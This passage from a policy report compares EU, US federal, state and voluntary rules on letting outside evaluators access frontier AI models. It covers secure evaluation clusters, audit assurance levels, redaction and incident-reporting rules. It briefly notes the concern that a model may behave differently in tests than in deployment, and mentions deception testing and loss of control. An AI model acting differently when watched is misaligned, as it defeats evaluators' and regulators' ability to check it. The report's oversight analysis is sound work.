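| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Yes, for companies that signed, with exceptions | "Adequate"; internals and less restricted versions where appropriate | The company chooses |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | US bill | Yes, for large developers | Records, staff and systems, as far as "reasonably necessary" | The developer may insist on its own premises |
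| FRONTIER Act, continuing assessment | US bill | Yes, for the very largest developers | The same, without redactions | The developer may set narrow security rules |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies promise to | Enough to check the company's own controls | Left open |

None of these rules requires a secure evaluation cluster. Unless the European Commission asked for more, a developer could probably comply with all of them without letting an outsider run code on the same system as a model's weights.

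### Europe's two routes

The EU AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, including for dangerous capabilities, but they can do much of this work themselves. Under Article 92, the Commission can also evaluate a model, either to check compliance when the company's documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do this and demand access to the model, including its source code, through interfaces or other technical means. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

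Article 92 grants a strong power, but only the Commission can use it. An evaluator such as METR can't invoke it to gain access to a model, though the Commission could appoint METR as an expert. The phrase "other technical means" is broad enough to cover activations or a protected cluster, though a company might dispute that reading. The Act leaves the detailed arrangements to implementing rules, which would be a natural place to specify attestation or limits on what evaluators may take out.

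Private evaluators get access through the Code of Practice, which signatories can use to show that they comply with the Act. According to Hurel and colleagues, the Code commits signatories to giving independent evaluators enough access, information, time and resources, including access to a model's internals and to versions without safeguards where appropriate. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

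For models already on the market, the Code lets the company provide access through an interface, on its premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the weights. It also bars companies from training on evaluators' inputs without permission. This ban addresses the worst consequence of a leaked benchmark, but the company may still read the questions. Evaluators who want to hide them need the double-blind methods described earlier.

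Hurel and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define what "adequate" access means in practice. A company could therefore argue that an interface with log-probabilities is enough, while Apollo would argue for access to activations.

### State bills

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would give developers some protection from lawsuits if a state-approved private body certified their models. Developers could refuse to admit outsiders, but they would then forgo this protection. AB 1405, another California bill from that year, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report auditor misconduct to that agency.

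Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits starting in 2028. Annual audits are better suited to a company's records and procedures than to its models, because a developer may release several models between audits.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American text on access is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July with four colleagues. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November but that it is still unclear what the next Congress will do on AI, so the bill is more useful as an example of a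 detailed design than as a prediction of US law.

It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and provides for two kinds of outside check:

- **A yearly audit.** This applies to developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over the previous three years. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own published safety framework.
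- **A continuing assessment.** This applies above $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending. An "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department, judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough, and reports at least every six months. It also covers models that the company uses only internally.

The assessment matters more, because a company whose framework promises little can easily pass an audit of whether it kept its promises.

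In both cases the developer must give timely access to records, staff, systems and anything else "reasonably necessary". The access clauses don't mention activations, fine-tuning or model versions without safety training. An assessor could argue that it needs these to judge a model's hidden behaviour, and the developer could reply that transcripts are enough.

Under the American bill, a developer that wrongly refuses faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. Refusing for the four weeks of a 20-business-day evaluation would cost up to $28 million, or 0.14 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million. The American bill also lets the Attorney General ask a court to order compliance, which is a more serious threat than the penalty.

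#### What the bill means for a cluster

The bill before the US House of Representatives lets a developer restrict the yearly auditor's note-taking and copying, stop the auditor from removing material, and require all work to take place on its premises. These rules make sense for reading confidential memos, but an evaluator who can't keep data can't analyze it statistically later, and on a broad reading even a table of scores could count as material. Licensed assessors get better terms, because the developer's security rules must be narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the assessor's report must describe any material limit on access.

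The bill would also let a developer load an unreleased model into a cluster without publishing a report on it. A developer has to publish a report when it deploys a new model, but giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment.

The rules for reporting results are better than anything evaluators have now. An assessor sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't hold back a bad finding until after a launch. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the assessor then has 7 days to state whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it and must describe and justify any redactions. If an official finds a redaction too broad, the department reviews it within another 30 days and may look at the unredacted text.

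These provisions govern finished reports. They would not help an evaluator who is waiting for the host to release one file from the cluster.

The rules also do little to ensure third-party assessment before a release. The transparency report on a new model must state how far third parties took part in assessing it, but a developer can report that none did. The department can order an extra assessment after a substantial change to a model. Otherwise, a developer could launch a model and withdraw it between two six-monthly reports.

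#### Who could be an assessor

For the yearly audit, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. This might exclude Accenture, which sells services to Anthropic and uses its models, depending on how regulators define "financial interest". Accenture would find it harder to qualify as a licensed assessor, because assessors must show that they are independent of the AI industry. METR might also have to explain the free tokens it receives, since applicants must disclose how they are funded.

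The bill would protect a licensed assessor from lawsuits if a model it had assessed caused a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. A non-profit with a few dozen staff could hardly insure itself against such claims, so without this protection only large firms might apply. But the protection also gives an assessor less to lose from careless work. The department can revoke an assessor's licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe, but only after the fact.

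Assessors may subcontract parts of the work to specialists, who take on the same obligations. An accounting firm could handle records and interviews itself and hire Apollo to test for deception. The duty to have an assessment starts only a year after the department licenses the first organisation with the capacity to do one, so a shortage of assessors could delay the scheme.

### The White House accord

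On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies promise internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest.

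The accord gives outside assessors a narrow task. It calls for "independent assessments of whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A company could meet this by letting an auditor confirm that its monitors raise alarms when they should. That would be valuable after the summer's break-ins, several of which went unnoticed for weeks, but the accord's wording doesn't require anyone to find out what a model can do or whether it behaves differently in tests.

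Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. Instead, the six companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. They can agree faster than a legislature, so this could quickly produce shared terms for evaluators, but those terms could suit the companies, particularly if evaluators don't take part in the meetings.

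Newsday reported in June that Trump had signed an order creating a framework for the federal government to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if their developers agree. That maximum is close to the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend. On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the White House to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process. The framework may contain useful rules on secure machines, but private evaluators and foreign governments can't adopt them unless it is published.

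### Levels of assurance

The proposals from researchers and industry fill some of these gaps. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, ranks audits by how far a reader can rely on their conclusions. It has four AI Assurance Levels:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and can mainly speak about a particular system. The paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier developers.
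- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, makes them less dependent on the company's statements and covers the company as a whole. It is the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 require auditors to take still less on trust. At AAL-4 they can rule out significant deception by the company. The paper considers neither level feasible yet, technically or organisationally.

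These levels are distinct from access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator can do to a model. An evaluator with full white-box access on a developer's own machine might still be unable to rule out that the developer had loaded a safer model than the public one. To reach AAL-4, auditors would need evidence about the machine and the public product as well as the model. Attestation could supply some of this evidence, but the attacks of 2025 and 2026 show why it can't yet supply all of it.

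The paper also recommends that findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold, for example after a change to the model. It proposes accreditation for auditing companies and a supervisory body like the one that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. Several of its authors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo and AVERI, that stand to gain from a larger market but would also be subject to the proposed supervision.

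### Three pillars and other guidance

Hurel and colleagues propose a framework with three pillars, and are more concerned with security than Brundage and his co-authors.

The first suggestion is that everyone use a common set of terms, either AL1 to AL3 or an agreed alternative, and state which kind of test needs which level. Otherwise Europe, Britain and the United States may each define adequate access differently, and an evaluator who works in all three would have to satisfy contradictory rules.

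The second is shared practice for granting, securing, monitoring and revoking access. Evaluators should ask only for what a test needs, and developers should build systems that make it hard to extract more than that. Hurel and colleagues also want cybersecurity specialists involved, because stolen passwords and forgotten accounts are old problems with known remedies. The AI Evaluator Forum, a recently founded group, is one place to agree on such practices.

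Third, evaluators and developers would collect data on actual incidents and use it to correct the taskforce's risk ratings. This exchange is modelled on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, through which technology companies coordinate their response to terrorist material. The incidents of July 2026, two months after the report appeared, would have been a good first test of it.

According to the British government's 2025 roadmap for AI assurance, which Hurel and colleagues quote, assessors "struggle to access the information they need" because companies worry about commercial secrets and security and have no established way to share it.

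Developers have their own guidance in the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which describes three uses for outside assessors: confirming a company's own results, testing its claims with independent methods, and supplying expertise the company lacks. It recommends using assessors "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the developer. An evaluator brought in only to supply missing expertise acts more as a contractor than as a check on the company.

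Governments have concentrated on the quality of the tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the EU, published its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) in July. The document is intended for third-party evaluators, and UK AISI expects it to make evaluations easier to compare. This would help if several clusters tested the same model, since different results could otherwise come from different methods.

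This activity has not produced settled practice. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard and described access decisions as ad hoc. The closest thing to a standard they mention is OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which vets security researchers before giving them more permissive models but covers only cybersecurity. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that access to non-public information usually depends on individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Scientists who met in Singapore in May 2026 concluded that the field still has to work out which access suits which test and do the engineering.

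### What a working protocol would have to settle

A protocol for a cluster would have to cover every step of an evaluation, from the first request to the deletion of the last file. The table compares the European Code, the FRONTIER Act, the accord and the taskforce's security controls. If none of them covers a step, the table lists anything from other sources that could help.

| Step | Covered by | Still open |
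|---|---|---|
| Request | Code, FRONTIER Act, accord (each for evaluators the company accepts or hires) | A deadline for the developer's answer; an appeal after a refusal |
| Vetting | FRONTIER Act (licences); taskforce (staff screening, security check) | Whether one developer must accept another's check |
| Scope and depth | Code ("adequate"); FRONTIER Act ("reasonably necessary") | Who settles a dispute before the release date |
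| Time and computing power | Code, in general terms | How many days and GPU hours |
| Choice of host | Code and FRONTIER Act, mostly at the developer's choice | When a neutral host or protected hardware is necessary |
| Proof that the tested model is the deployed one | None | Everything; fingerprints and output comparisons could help |
| Secrecy of the test | Code (no training on inputs) | Whether the developer may read the questions |
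| Approval of the evaluator's code | None | Who reviews it, how fast, and on what grounds they may refuse |
| Monitoring during the run | Taskforce (session logs, query reviews) | What the logs may contain; who may stop a run |
| Release of files from the cluster | Taskforce (no-export environments) | Size limits, reviewers and deadlines for results |
| Publication | FRONTIER Act (reasons for redactions, official review) | The same rights for evaluators without a licence |
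| Revocation and deletion | Taskforce (expiring accounts, checklists, duty to destroy data) | Protection against revocation after a bad result; proof of deletion |
| Incident reporting | FRONTIER Act (72 hours; 24 if lives are at risk); taskforce (contract terms) | Duties of the host; leaks of test questions |

No document covers two of the steps, both of which are specific to running someone else's code next to an AI model. Lawyers can adapt rules on vetting and confidentiality from financial audits, but a financial auditor doesn't ask a bank to run an unfamiliar program beside its most valuable asset. The closest precedent for code approval is the double-blind procedure.

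Some entries that look complete have gaps. The 72-hour deadline in the FRONTIER Act starts when a developer has enough facts to believe an incident has happened, so a break-in that nobody notices for months, like Anthropic's, would not put the developer in breach. The reportable incidents include unauthorised access to weights and loss of control of a model, but not the theft of activations or of an evaluator's private questions. The duty to report falls on the developer, so if a cloud company ran the cluster and found an intruder, its contract would have to require it to tell the developer and the evaluator.

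Some of the taskforce's suggested contract terms could cause difficulties. One requires the evaluator to report dual-use capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours. Prompt reporting lets the developer fix a dangerous fault, but it can also reveal a secret test before the evaluator has finished. Another term is a non-compete clause to protect intellectual property. A broad clause could stop a small evaluator from testing a rival developer's model, and there are few evaluators. The taskforce also suggests liability waivers for good-faith research, which an evaluator should ask for in return for accepting these terms.

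### Is it too early for a standard?

Developers can reasonably argue for waiting, because the field changes quickly and a rule that prescribed today's methods might soon require the wrong ones. When NIST, the US standards institute, outlined a draft standard for testing AI in general, it decided against detailed prescriptions for the same reason and planned a framework to help people design their own tests. The Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, asked in its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose models, arguing that these pose challenges other AI does not.

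The history of protected hardware supports the argument against naming specific hardware in rules. A rule written in 2024 might have certified machines that evaluators shouldn't trust. It might have required enclaves on H100s, whose links to one another are not encrypted, and accepted AMD's Milan processors, whose root secret researchers have since extracted.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, raised a related problem in its comments on OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules. The blueprint called for outside audits and evaluations of severe risks, but these depended on methods that did not yet exist. A law requiring such audits immediately could lead companies to buy superficial ones, because nobody could provide anything better.

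*Frontier AI Auditing* offers the evaluators' best reply, which is to standardise the process and let auditors choose their methods. It recommends standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and it recommends that auditors set their own measures instead of checking ones the company has picked. Without common terms, developers can influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the public learns. SecureBio's test of Astra was shortened for reasons unrelated to the immaturity of the science.

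The lack of methods is also a weaker reason to wait than it appears, because evaluators need access to develop them. Goyal and colleagues could measure the value of activations only because they worked on open models. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that leading developers run early pilots at AAL-3, before anyone requires that level.

The FRONTIER Act takes a middle course that the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises as flexible. Each licence applicant proposes its own methods and explains how it will keep them up to date. The government can revoke the licence if new technology makes those methods obsolete. This avoids writing a particular benchmark or chip into law, but gives the officials who approve the plans a great deal of power. If they approved only plans that relied on interviews and documents, no developer would need to build a cluster.

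Developers and evaluators could agree now on notice periods, a minimum test time, reasons for redactions and how to report break-ins. None of these depends on which probe works best or which chip is safest. Requirements for hardware and for reading activations should stay provisional, with a fixed review date, until someone has run such tests on a closed frontier model.
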